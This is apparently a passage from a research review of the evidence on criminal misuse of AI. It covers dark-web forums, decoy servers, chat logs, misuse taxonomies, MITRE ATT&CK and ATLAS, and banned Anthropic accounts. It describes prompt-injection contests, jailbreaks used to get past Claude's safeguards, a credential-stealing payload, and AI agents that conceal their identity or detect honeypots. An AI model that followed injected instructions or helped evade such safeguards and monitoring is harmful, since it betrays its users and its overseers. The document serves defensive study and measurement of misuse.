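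#### What forum members do with AI

Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had transformed cybercrime. Many threads were about "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertise as free of safeguards. People constantly asked for free access to these chatbots but rarely described doing anything useful with them. The apparent developers of one eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Discussion of these products declined after early 2024.

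Forum members who could already program said that ordinary chatbots saved them time, mostly on routine code and often for lawful projects. Novices benefited much less because they couldn't spot the chatbots' mistakes and could easily find ready-made attack scripts. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability.

AI helped more with schemes that already depended on volume. Members used it to fill hundreds of web pages with text to attract advertising money, to write e-books, and to keep up conversations in romance scams. These schemes still took a lot of manual work. One person who sold sexual content with a deepfaked face described answering customers in a cloned voice and occasionally appearing on video calls. Others sold fake nude images of real women for about a dollar each. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to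 measure how well safeguards work, because sellers would struggle to charge for a service that anyone could get free from a mainstream model.

They also found evidence that safeguards slow people down. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open-weight models, whose safeguards don't change after release, but found them slower and less capable.

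Forum members' use of AI changed somewhat in 2026. Hughes and colleagues extended their sample to July, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely. Members had begun using Claude for programming on a large scale, much as legitimate developers had. Some used AI agents for dull administrative work and for running bots. Others offered AI skills for hire or pretended to resell Claude subscriptions. The team still saw no major disruption of the technical side of cybercrime. This conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on much less close reading than their account of the earlier years, and the models were improving quickly at the time.

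#### AI in fraud discussions on Dread

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied fraud on Dread, a Reddit-like forum reachable only through Tor, software that hides users' locations. They started with the forum's main fraud community and listed the 20 other communities its members mentioned most. After removing general discussion boards, marketplace channels and communities with fewer than 100 posts, they had nine communities, with 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026.

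They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, from acquiring technical skills to laundering the money, and searched for 32 AI-related terms such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT".

| Stage | Typical subject | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
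| Technique | Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Getting past banks' defences | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Only 8 of the 1,102 mentions fall in the last two stages. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that fraudsters have adopted AI mainly for building knowledge, and hardly at all for carrying out the fraud and collecting the money. AI terms first appeared in those two stages in May 2024 and February 2025, although members of the hacking community had been using some of the terms since 2018.

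The contrast is weaker than it looks because few people post in those communities at all. If members there had mentioned AI as often as members of communities in the three middle stages did, there would have been about 25 mentions instead of 8. The gap is still real, but with so few mentions, a handful of threads could narrow it considerably. The hacking community also accounts for most of the difference between early and late stages. People who discuss forged documents, which Sundriyal and colleagues count among the later stages, mention AI about as often as people who discuss fraud methods.

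A keyword search also measures how often people mention AI rather than how often they use it. It would count a complaint about AI-written posts and miss a fraudster who had ChatGPT write every message to a bank but never mentioned it. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gap reflects a limit to what AI can do for these crimes, a delay, or how criminals talk in semi-public places.

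#### Whether forum talk understates or overstates use

Criminal forums may exaggerate some misuse of AI and miss some of it. Sellers exaggerate what their tools can do, newcomers speculate about news stories, and some members post AI-written text to build a reputation. But criminals with a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret, and professional groups may not need forums. The Cambodian scammers whom OpenAI caught, for example, could learn from colleagues. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that open forums give little insight into invitation-only groups and larger actors.

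Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods tend to spread. When earlier tools worked, people sold them, wrote guides to them and offered support, so if AI had transformed hacking, some of this trade should have appeared on the forums. The argument works well for specialised criminal tools but less well for AI, because the most useful AI products are ordinary subscriptions that anyone can buy. They saw this with bots that browse online marketplaces. Members who asked for one were generally told to use mainstream companies' agents, and no market for these bots developed on the forums.

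A lack of forum discussion about a type of misuse can also mean either that members have mastered it or that few of them attempt it. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that members talked less because they had worked out how to do it. They read the lack of discussion about AI agents running criminal services as a sign that few people use them that way. Both readings may be right, since a record of earlier experiments supports the first, but a count of threads couldn't distinguish them.

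Forum posts probably overstate the importance of chatbots made for crime and understate routine use of mainstream ones. They are most informative about the obstacles ordinary criminals face, but they are a poor guide to the skilled groups in Google's and Anthropic's case reports, so the lack of disruption seen on forums doesn't contradict those reports.

### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, is a machine that researchers put online to attract and record attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so its records contain far fewer innocent users than a chatbot's logs do, although search engines and research projects that scan the internet also show up in them. Researchers have used decoys to study AI agents that attack servers of any kind, and also attackers who abuse other people's AI servers, though these attackers don't necessarily use the AI for harm.

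#### Abuse of exposed AI servers

Many people run open-weight models with the program Ollama, which doesn't ask for a password by default. If they connect it to the internet carelessly, anyone can use their model and perhaps break into the machine. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, built a decoy that imitates such a server without running a model. The simpler version returns fixed answers, and the more elaborate one can also do basic sums, repeat a phrase on request and remember what a visitor did earlier.

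They ran two copies of each version for 84 days, from June to September 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. One address sent 63,690 requests, about 22% of the total, to a single decoy.

In about 79% of the interactions, visitors only asked which software or models the server was running. Another 56,063 interactions were requests to a model, and more than half of these were simple arithmetic, such as 7 times 8. Visitors were probably checking that a model was there and worked. Some then asked for files that might contain passwords or cloud credentials, or tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency. One group of requests would have made the model show its users a message asking for Bitcoin.

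Only 19 requests, about 1 in 3,000 of those sent to the models, asked for plainly harmful content, such as a recipe for methamphetamine. Visitors also tried 501 times to download models altered so that they no longer refuse requests, which suggests more interest in harmful uses than the 19 requests do. One visitor tried to set up a chatbot that would present itself as an AI with a soul and recruit students for a supposed international research institute. Of the activity the decoys recorded, this most resembles the propaganda in providers' case reports.

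The low number of harmful requests is only weak evidence that attackers don't want free models for crime. Anyone planning to write malware on a stolen server would presumably test the server first, and a decoy without a model fails any test harder than simple addition. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use the decoys to attack someone else, but the decoys couldn't have helped with an attack.

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) imitated a wider range of AI services on a single server, including Ollama and the interfaces customers use to reach commercial models. It too used prepared answers instead of a real model, which would have cost more, made the results harder to reproduce, and given attackers something to misuse. The server also blocked all new outgoing connections so that attackers could not use it against others.

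In eight weeks the decoy received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, 71% of which sent only one. The most important find was a program that steals credentials. Three addresses sent it in 601 requests to an imitation of LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many companies' models. On a real server with the same weakness, it would have searched for about 80 kinds of passwords and keys, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud. It would then have hidden what it found in an ordinary-looking reply, so a company that watched only for suspicious outgoing connections wouldn't have noticed. A second version with more features appeared three days after the first, so somebody was still developing it.

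This helps explain how criminals get stolen API keys like the French-speaking hacktivist's. The decoy recorded the theft of keys, while a provider sees what people do with them afterwards. Hammouchi and Lenzini also planted fake keys to trace how thieves would use them, but nobody used one during the eight weeks. They present the deployment as a test of the system and make no claims about attackers in general, which is sensible given one server and three sources.

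#### Identifying the AI behind an attack

An attack on an ordinary decoy may come from a person, a script or an AI agent. An outsider recording AI-enabled attacks has to determine which it was, and ideally also identify the model. In one campaign, the security company Palo Alto Networks could identify the model, DeepSeek, and the agent software, Hermes Agent, because the attacker had accidentally left the logs exposed, but victims rarely get to see such logs.

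In 2024, researchers began hiding instructions in decoys to make AI agents reveal themselves. Newer models increasingly notice and ignore such instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) therefore designed decoys that require an agent to give clues about itself before it gets what they offer. One decoy offers keys and passwords for a set of electrical substations, but the agent must first name its model, write several justifications for the record, and wait for a deliberately slow reply.

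When asked for their model name, many agents give the right one, though often after trying false ones. Of the 15 models tested, 13 claimed at some point to be a 2024 version of Claude. Pasquini and colleagues therefore discard names that agents commonly give falsely and accept the first plausible name that remains. This identified the correct model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they accepted the first name given.

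If no usable name remains, the researchers use software that counts short sequences of letters in the agent's justifications and finds the known model whose past writing is most similar. Together, the two methods picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs, depending on the decoy. When the researchers told agents to hide their identity, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped identify the model.

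The software that runs the model, called the harness, leaves traces of its own. For example, Hermes Agent shortens anything that looks like a secret key before the model reads it, so the model may later try to log in with the shortened key. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply. Pasquini and colleagues used clues like these to identify which of four harnesses was running, and they were right in 92% of runs.

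If this worked on live attacks, outsiders could learn which models attackers use, including open-weight ones that no provider monitors. They could check Google's suggestion that Russian groups rarely use Gemini because they prefer to run their own models. But all these accuracy figures come from attacks the researchers staged. The writing classifier also has a fixed list of models and always picks the closest match, so it would misidentify any model not on the list.

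Records from decoys will also under-represent attackers who tell their AI agents how to spot them. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent recognised 97% of common decoys when its instructions listed the warning signs, but only 19% when they didn't.

### Public chat logs

Of these sources, only public chat logs contain complete conversations with a model. The best known is WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations published without identifying details. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) reports that WildChat contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 1, 2024.

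The people in WildChat are not typical users. They accepted that strangers would read their chats in exchange for free access, a condition that should deter anyone planning a serious crime. But they didn't have to register, and the dataset's creators warned that this anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a service that could identify them.

WildChat's creators reported that automatic filters rated about 10% of users' messages as toxic, but toxic messages aren't necessarily malicious. A violent or sexual story can count as toxic even if it harms nobody, while the filters may miss a politely worded request for a phishing email. An evaluator would therefore have to go through the conversations again to find real misuse. Ready-made samples may not help, because they can leave out relevant conversations. Potts and Sudhof, who studied how AI systems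 fail users, first removed the conversations that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial or explicit, which are the ones a misuse researcher would want most.

A bigger problem is that the conversations are with older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so they can't show what attackers get from current ones. ShareChat, a newer collection, ends in October 2025, so it has no conversations with models released in 2026. Potts and Sudhof partly solved this for their own study by giving 2,000 old requests to four newer models and analysing the new answers. An evaluator could do the same with harmful requests to see whether newer models refuse them or help more.

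This updates the answers but not the requests. Potts and Sudhof could use only conversations with a single user message, because nobody knows how the user would have replied to a different answer. People also ask for different things now. In 2023 they typed a question and copied the reply, but the attackers in recent case reports leave agents to work for hours, so an old request for malicious code is a poor substitute for current ones.

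#### Why contest entries don't count as misuse

Some of the largest public collections of attacks come from contests. In LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft helped to organise, participants wrote emails with hidden instructions to try to make an AI email assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. The organisers collected 208,095 different attacks from 839 participants, an average of about 248 each. That is many times the number of observations Guru and colleagues extracted from banned accounts.

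The number is so large because the contest made it easy to try again. Participants had permission, a fixed target and feedback on their attempts, and they risked nothing by failing. A real attacker has to find a victim who uses such an assistant, may get only a few attempts, and wants money or information instead of points. Like most of the traffic at the Ollama decoys, the entries also record attacks on an AI system rather than the use of AI to attack someone else.

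Contest data are valuable for testing defences, because hundreds of motivated people will find weaknesses that a small team would miss. They can show that a technique works against a particular assistant. But if half the entries used the same trick, an evaluator couldn't conclude that real attackers favour it, because it might only have been popular for scoring well under the contest's rules.

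## How records are sorted into tactics and attack techniques

Researchers have to sort records from any source before they can see patterns in them. A sorting scheme, or taxonomy, can group cases by the attacker's goal, the method, the stage of the attack or the harm done. This choice determines which cases look alike, and so which skills an evaluator decides to test.

### Goal, method, stage or harm

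*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a fraud that fits under all four headings. Scammers used AI to impersonate several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call, and the worker sent the scammers $25 million.

| Sorted by | Label for this case | A case that gets the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Scam and fraud | A romance scam run with invented personas |
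| Method | Impersonation of real people | Robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice, apparently meant to keep voters at home |
| Stage | Delivery (the call), then actions on objectives (the transfer) | An email that carries malware |
| Harm | Financial loss | A ransom paid to hackers |

An evaluator will usually want records sorted by method, because a test can measure how well a model clones a voice but can't measure "fraud" in general. A regulator who wants to know which victims need protection would care more about the harm, and a bank looking for the best moment to block a payment would care about the stage of the attack.

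The records also limit the choice of taxonomy, since news reports seldom include the prompts and AI companies often don't know the outcome. The Russian group's encryption request has a clear method and a likely stage but no known harm, so it couldn't be classified by harm.

Sorting by harm brings in people whom a record of users would miss. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. In one, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of classmates who had never used it. The team gave each incident one label for the harm to an individual child, one for any wider harm, and one for what went wrong. For 112 incidents, the public reports gave too little detail to label the individual harm.

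Researchers can also sort records by several principles at once. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks on AI systems by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. ATT&CK sorts by goal, which it calls a tactic, and by method, which it calls a technique. Extra labels preserve more detail, but labellers must make more judgements and each combination of labels contains fewer cases.

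### Google's 2024 taxonomy of reported misuse

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google built one of the first taxonomies of generative AI misuse based on real cases. They took their initial categories from earlier research, then looked for reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. A monitoring tool searched millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and news sites. The team also searched manually for terms such as "deepfake" and "Midjourney" combined with words like "victim" and "fake". After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases.

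Two researchers read each report independently and noted the tactics in it. They discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus, and revised the categories as new patterns appeared. Where they could, they also recorded who was responsible, who the target was and what the main goal seemed to be, which they admit was sometimes an educated guess. They don't report how often the two readers disagreed, so readers of the paper can't tell how much the results depend on those discussions.

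The taxonomy mainly divides tactics into those that exploit what an AI system can do and those that compromise the system itself. Five of the ten tactics in the first group involve realistic depictions of people. The team separated most of these five by whether the person is real, whether the depiction acts in real time, and how people use it. For example, phoning voters with a cloned voice is impersonation, altering a photograph of a real protester is appropriated likeness, and giving an invented activist a social media account is sockpuppeting. Sexual images have their own categories because they are unusually damaging and AI companies generally ban them regardless of use.

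The second group has nine tactics, such as prompt injection (slipping in instructions that the model's operator didn't intend), jailbreaking, and poisoning the data used to train a model.

| Tactic | Times recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 55 | 22% |
| Scaling and amplification (mass-producing content or automating its spread) | 34 | 14% |
| Sockpuppeting | 31 | 12% |
| Falsification (fabricating documents, events or other evidence) | 29 | 12% |
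| Non-consensual intimate imagery of adults | 22 | 9% |
| Appropriated likeness | 20 | 8% |
| The other four ways of exploiting AI's capabilities | 28 | 11% |
| All nine ways of compromising AI systems | 30 | 12% |

The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by making money from products and services (21%), scams and fraud (18%), research (15%) and harassment (6%). The underlying counts add up to 249 across only 191 cases, so these percentages are shares of tactic labels, not of cases. A propaganda campaign with fake personas and mass posting counts twice, and a simple voice clone once. Marchal and colleagues present the figures as shares of cases, and *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data* (Iyer, 2024) repeats them that way.

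Research demonstrations also distort the totals. Of the 30 labels for compromising AI systems, 28 came from researchers looking for weaknesses. The two real-world cases were a tool that lets artists spoil their images as training data and a chatbot built to answer without restrictions. Without the research cases, 210 of 212 labels (99%) were for exploiting AI's capabilities.

#### How much skill misuse required

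Marchal and colleagues found that most cases required little technical skill. People used widely available features, often for long-standing tactics such as forgery and impersonation that AI had made cheaper. Some uses broke no rules. For example, activists recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to lobby Congress, and political campaigns made their own candidates look better without disclosing that they had used AI.

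This was a reasonable description of misuse that reached the news, but the team noted that it might miss covert uses, such as disguising malicious code. Only 3 of the 249 labels were for cyberattacks, fewer than for parody, so an evaluator who set priorities by these shares would have almost ignored hacking.

Hacking is much more prominent in later records. Jones reported in *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (September 2026) that state-linked and criminal hackers were using automation and AI agents to find victims and get past defences. In most of the 2024 cases, a model produced text, an image or a voice and a person did the rest, but an agent may now do much of the work.

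The finding about skill still partly holds, but for a different reason. The misuse of 2023 was mostly simple, so unskilled people could do it. Some of the operations in the 2026 case reports were complicated, but the model supplied much of the skill. A taxonomy should therefore record the operator's skill separately from the difficulty of what the operator achieved.

### From free text to labels

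Researchers call assigning labels "coding" and the people who do it "coders". A coder has to decide which parts of a record matter, what the attacker did, and which category fits. Coders can disagree on any of these.

Coders often disagree about what to label in the first place. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), a dataset of labelled reports on cyberattacks, two coders separately read a report on a phishing campaign and made 22 and 19 annotations. Both coders marked the same item in only 11 cases, and their labels agreed in 8 of them. Together they made about 30 different annotations, so they fully agreed on roughly a quarter. The published agreement score for this report is 0.65, which sounds much better, apparently because it covers only those 11 cases.

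Coders also disagree about how much they may infer. If a report says that malware was still running after a restart, the attacker must have used some technique to keep it there, but the report may not name it. Some coders will label the technique and others won't. *CTI2TTP* (2026), another labelled dataset, lists such implied techniques among the most common sources of disagreement. The usual remedy is a written rule with examples, which makes coders more consistent even if the rule is a bad one.

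Many records need more than one label. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 reports on real intrusions. One typical sentence describes a macro that drops a script, which then starts the Windows tool PowerShell to download more malware. It needs one label for running commands and another for bringing in tools from outside. Of the 1,281 sentences that described any technique, 40% had at least two labels, and one had nine. Allowing only one label per sentence would have lost 747 of the 2,028 labels, more than a third.

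Misuse records pose the same problem on a larger scale, because one account may contain months of activity.

#### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of records on which two coders give the same answer, but this can be misleading. Suppose two coders read 100 records and decide whether each one involves phishing:

| | Coder B says yes | Coder B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
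| Coder A says yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A says no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80% of the 100 records. But each coder says yes to 30% of the records, so they would often agree even if they answered at random at that rate. Both would say yes 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say no 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree 58% of the time by chance.

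Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance (Pe) from the observed agreement (Po), and divides by the most that the coders could have gained over chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the coders achieved about half the possible improvement over chance.

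Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. If two coders reviewed 100 records, both said yes to 2, both said no to 78, and each alone said yes to 10 of the other 20, they would agree on 80%, but kappa would be only about 0.05. Such categories are common in this field. Ryan and colleagues' coders used 114 techniques, of which 56 appeared five times or fewer, including 27 that appeared only once.

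Researchers disagree on what counts as a good score. Ryan and colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.68 after relabelling many of the difficult sentences, which they call "substantial" agreement, following a widely used scale. Jiao and colleagues use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and a stricter convention that only scores above 0.80 support firm conclusions. Their coders scored 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on what went wrong, so they treat their findings about causes as provisional. The score for causes is probably lower because coders often have to work out the cause, while news reports usually state the harm.

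Coders can also agree and both be wrong. If the codebook's rule is to label any encryption of code as an attempt to hide malware, both coders will give that label to the Russian group's request, but also to harmless requests from ordinary programmers.

### Language models as coders

Two people can't read tens of thousands of records, so researchers increasingly have language models label them. On some tasks, the models agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations responded to AI incidents, the two human labellers had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, and the model had kappas of 0.84 and 0.88 with them.

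This suggests that the model's mistakes were no worse than normal differences between people, at least on that task. But such comparisons are often small. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats agreement between people as the ceiling for a model, but it had only three to six pairs of human coders per topic, so the comparison had almost no statistical power. In one pairing, the model and a person agreed perfectly, possibly because that person had seen the model's labels.

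Refining a prompt and testing it on the same records can also overstate how well a model will label new ones. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) reports that the kappa between model and human labels rose from 0.76 to 0.97 after the researchers refined the prompt. Agreement between the two researchers themselves was only 0.89. Both model figures came from the same 100 incidents, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. The researchers could have checked this with little extra work by testing the refined prompt on a new sample.

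Models do much worse when they have to choose among hundreds of technical categories. Ryan and colleagues gave seven open-weight models a list of 211 ATT&CK techniques. In the best configuration, only 21% of the labels the model assigned were right, and it found 23% of the correct ones. When the team had another model look up the definitions of likely techniques first, these figures rose to 27% and 41%. Many errors came from matching keywords. For example, when attackers had "staged" ransomware on each machine, one model chose Data Staged, a technique for gathering data before stealing it.

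These results probably understate what a company could achieve today. Ryan and colleagues used older models in compressed form and excluded commercial ones because many organisations won't send sensitive incident reports to an outside provider. The human labels were also imperfect, so even a flawless model would not have received a perfect score.

Average accuracy can also hide large differences between categories. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) used votes from three models to label 6,639 incidents and check a ranking of security risks by OWASP, a community of security practitioners. When the models labelled an incident as prompt injection, they were right 93% of the time. They were right only 13% of the time for weaknesses in the numerical indexes that AI systems use to look up documents, because they confused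 these with poisoned data. The raw counts would therefore greatly overestimate how often the rarer index weaknesses occur.

All of those checks used records of software flaws. Lambros and Wilson had no accuracy measurements for the 342 incidents from a database of AI harms. Those incidents matter most for a misuse corpus because they include most of the deepfakes and disinformation.

### Where categories break down

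#### Overlapping categories

Some categories overlap, so better coders wouldn't solve every problem. OWASP's candidate list included misinformation, weaponised abuse of AI, and attacks that get round safety measures through images, video or audio. A political deepfake can be all three, because the first category describes the output, the second the attacker's intent, and the third the method, but coders have to choose one.

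Making coders choose a single label can change a ranking. Misinformation came second when Lambros and Wilson ranked risks by incidents but thirteenth in the experts' vote. It ranked so high by incidents partly because coders gave that label to cases that could just as well have gone under either of the other two headings. Letting coders assign several labels would remove the need to choose. Recording the method, goal and harm separately would be better still, because each would then have its own label.

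Some taxonomies also combine attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. The "misuse" category in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) includes prompt injection and jailbreaking alongside deepfakes and disinformation. Marchal and colleagues count both kinds as misuse but separate them at the first level, so a reader can easily exclude either kind. With a single category, the reader would have to recode the cases to do this.

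#### Unclear intent

In security work, a coder can't tell from any definition of a technique whether a request to scan a network came from the network's owner or an intruder. Jiao and colleagues had similar trouble outside security, where their coders' agreement was among its lowest when they had to separate malicious use from merely improper use.

A coder can mark such cases as ambiguous, but somebody still has to decide how to count them. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a model that sorted 163,754 irregularities in add-ons for AI agents by apparent intent, with a separate branch for ambiguous cases. For the headline result, the researchers combined this branch with the harmless ones, which gave 18.9% adversarial and 81.1% non-adversarial. This reduces the risk of false accusations, but it makes 18.9% a minimum. A better summary would report the ambiguous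 share separately.

AI companies can sometimes learn enough about a user to tell whether a request is meant for attack or defence. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic now sends higher-risk requests that could serve either purpose through a verification programme for security professionals. This helps Anthropic decide who gets access, but it can't establish the intent behind old records, and an attacker may also have a legitimate job in security.

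#### New behaviour

A taxonomy also reflects what its writers expected. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) describes how people defending against political manipulation in Taiwan and India expected mostly deceptive deepfakes of candidates but saw relatively few. Much of what they saw was humorous or flattering, or was low-quality "AI slop" that didn't portray candidates. A codebook with a single category for deepfakes would have missed or misclassified most of this material.

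Language models sometimes invent categories that a classification scheme lacks. In the study of agent add-ons, the model used three codes that weren't in the final scheme, including one for undisclosed referral fees. These codes covered 27 of the 163,754 irregularities, so they barely affected the totals, but they may point to real behaviour that the designers had overlooked. Seven of the planned categories received no cases.

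Jiao and colleagues coded a trial batch first, then added categories such as over-reliance on a chatbot, which taxonomies designed for adults didn't cover well. But changing the categories later makes it harder to measure trends. If coders add a category halfway through and don't relabel the earlier records, its count will rise from zero even if the behaviour was there all along. A large corpus therefore needs to include the original text and the taxonomy version used for each label.

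In June 2026, Guru and colleagues pointed out that MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue had no entries for an AI agent running an attack by itself. The October version added techniques that involve AI, so anyone comparing records from before and after that update will have to check whether an increase reflects a change in attackers' behavior or the new entries.

### MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has the same basic structure as ATT&CK.

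| | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Attacks on computers and networks | Attacks on AI systems |
| Size | 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks (October 2026) | 16 tactics and about 101 techniques (May 2026) |
| Evidence | Mainly reports of real attacks | Real attacks, security exercises and academic research |
| Example | An intruder encrypts malware so that security software won't recognise it | An outsider hides instructions in a document for a company's AI assistant to read |

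Two ATLAS tactics have no counterpart in ATT&CK. As CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains, AI Model Access covers how much access the attacker has to a model, from sending it questions over the internet to holding a full copy. AI Attack Staging covers preparation specific to attacking AI, such as training a substitute model to practise fooling the real one.

ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE, so the number rose by about half in eight months. Part of that growth comes from better coverage of AI agents, and Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. Researchers can add a technique that no criminal has ever used, so the increase doesn't show that attacks on AI rose by half.

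MITRE gives each technique one of three maturity levels. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. This distinction would have helped readers of the 2024 taxonomy, where nearly all the attacks on AI systems came from research. An evaluator who wants tests based on real misuse should start with the realized techniques. However, a single incident is enough for a technique to qualify, and the level doesn't measure how common the technique is.

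Analysts can also use ATLAS to study incidents involving one product. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), part of MITRE, used it to map incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and looked for techniques that attackers depend on. Blocking one of these techniques could stop several kinds of attack.

A record of someone using AI to attack a company usually belongs in ATT&CK, but an operation may also need ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators used crafted prompts and false personas to get past Claude's safeguards, then had Claude attack about 30 organisations. Getting past the safeguards was an attack on an AI system, while the intrusions used ordinary hacking techniques. An analyst who coded only the intrusions would miss how the attackers got Claude to help.

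The boundary between ATT&CK and ATLAS is also becoming less clear. According to Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, the latest version of ATT&CK includes prompt injection, an attack on AI that ATLAS already covered. ATT&CK also has a technique for fake audio, images and video, but it applies whether the attacker used AI or ordinary editing software. Counting cases under that technique can't show how often attackers used AI, so a misuse corpus has to record the AI's role separately.

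Neither catalogue was designed for fraud, which makes up a large share of the misuse in news reports. MITRE has since released a third, the Fight Fraud Framework, which describes fraudsters' tactics and techniques. Analysts could use it to classify the $25 million video call more precisely than they can with a list of network intrusion techniques.

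## What 832 banned accounts showed when mapped and scored

Guru and colleagues used ATT&CK to classify a year of cyber misuse on Anthropic's services. They studied the 832 accounts, among those Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity, that had enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. Anthropic banned more accounts in that period, but Guru and colleagues don't say how many.

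The team picked out the techniques described in Anthropic's summary of each account and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. About 99% of the observations matched ATT&CK's catalogue for company networks, and the rest matched its catalogue for mobile phones. Guru and colleagues call each account an "actor", although one attacker may have had several accounts.

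The study included only accounts with enough detail to map, so busy accounts are overrepresented. If Anthropic banned someone after a single request for malware, the study probably left that account out. The median account in the study used AI for 16 techniques, and the median for all banned accounts is probably lower.

### What the attackers used Claude for

Most of the accounts used Claude to write malicious software or to hide it.

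| Technique or tactic | What it involves | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (tactic) | Any way of avoiding detection | 84.4% |
| Malware development | Writing a malicious program | 67.3% |
| Obfuscated files or information | Scrambling code so that security software won't recognise it | 64.7% |
| Data from local system | Collecting files from an infected computer | 55.9% |
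| Impair defences | Switching off or tampering with security software | 54.9% |
| Process injection | Running malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral Movement (tactic) | Moving from one machine to others on the same network | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which made up about 97 of the 13,873 observations (0.7%). Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration (taking data out of the network) and impact together made up 8.7%. Attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts, were also rarer than Guru and colleagues would expect from real intrusions. They conclude that attackers mostly use AI to prepare and rely on it much less once they are inside a network.

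That is probably right, but bans may exaggerate the contrast. An attacker banned for writing malware has to get any later help from a new account or another company's model. This study would miss that help or count it as a different actor's.

The labels also don't show whether an attack took place. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents, includes an analysis of 11 months of the same Anthropic data. It explains that a technique counted whether the actor had Claude write code for it or carry it out. A program that copies files from a victim's computer would count as "data from local system" even if nobody installed it, so the 55.9% in the table doesn't mean that over half of the accounts took files from victims.

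### How ARiES scores an account

Guru and colleagues also scored each account from 0 to 100 to identify which ones deserved the most attention. The AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, adds up points for three signals.

| Signal | Maximum points | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, outside intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection |
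| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's ability to enable the harm, and an interface that makes automation easy |
| Impact | 30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences |

Claude grades the actor's technical skill from the prompts and tools used. The total score places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier. Anthropic has published the maximum for each of the score's three parts, but not the points for each item within them or the scores at which the tiers begin, so an outsider can't recalculate a score.

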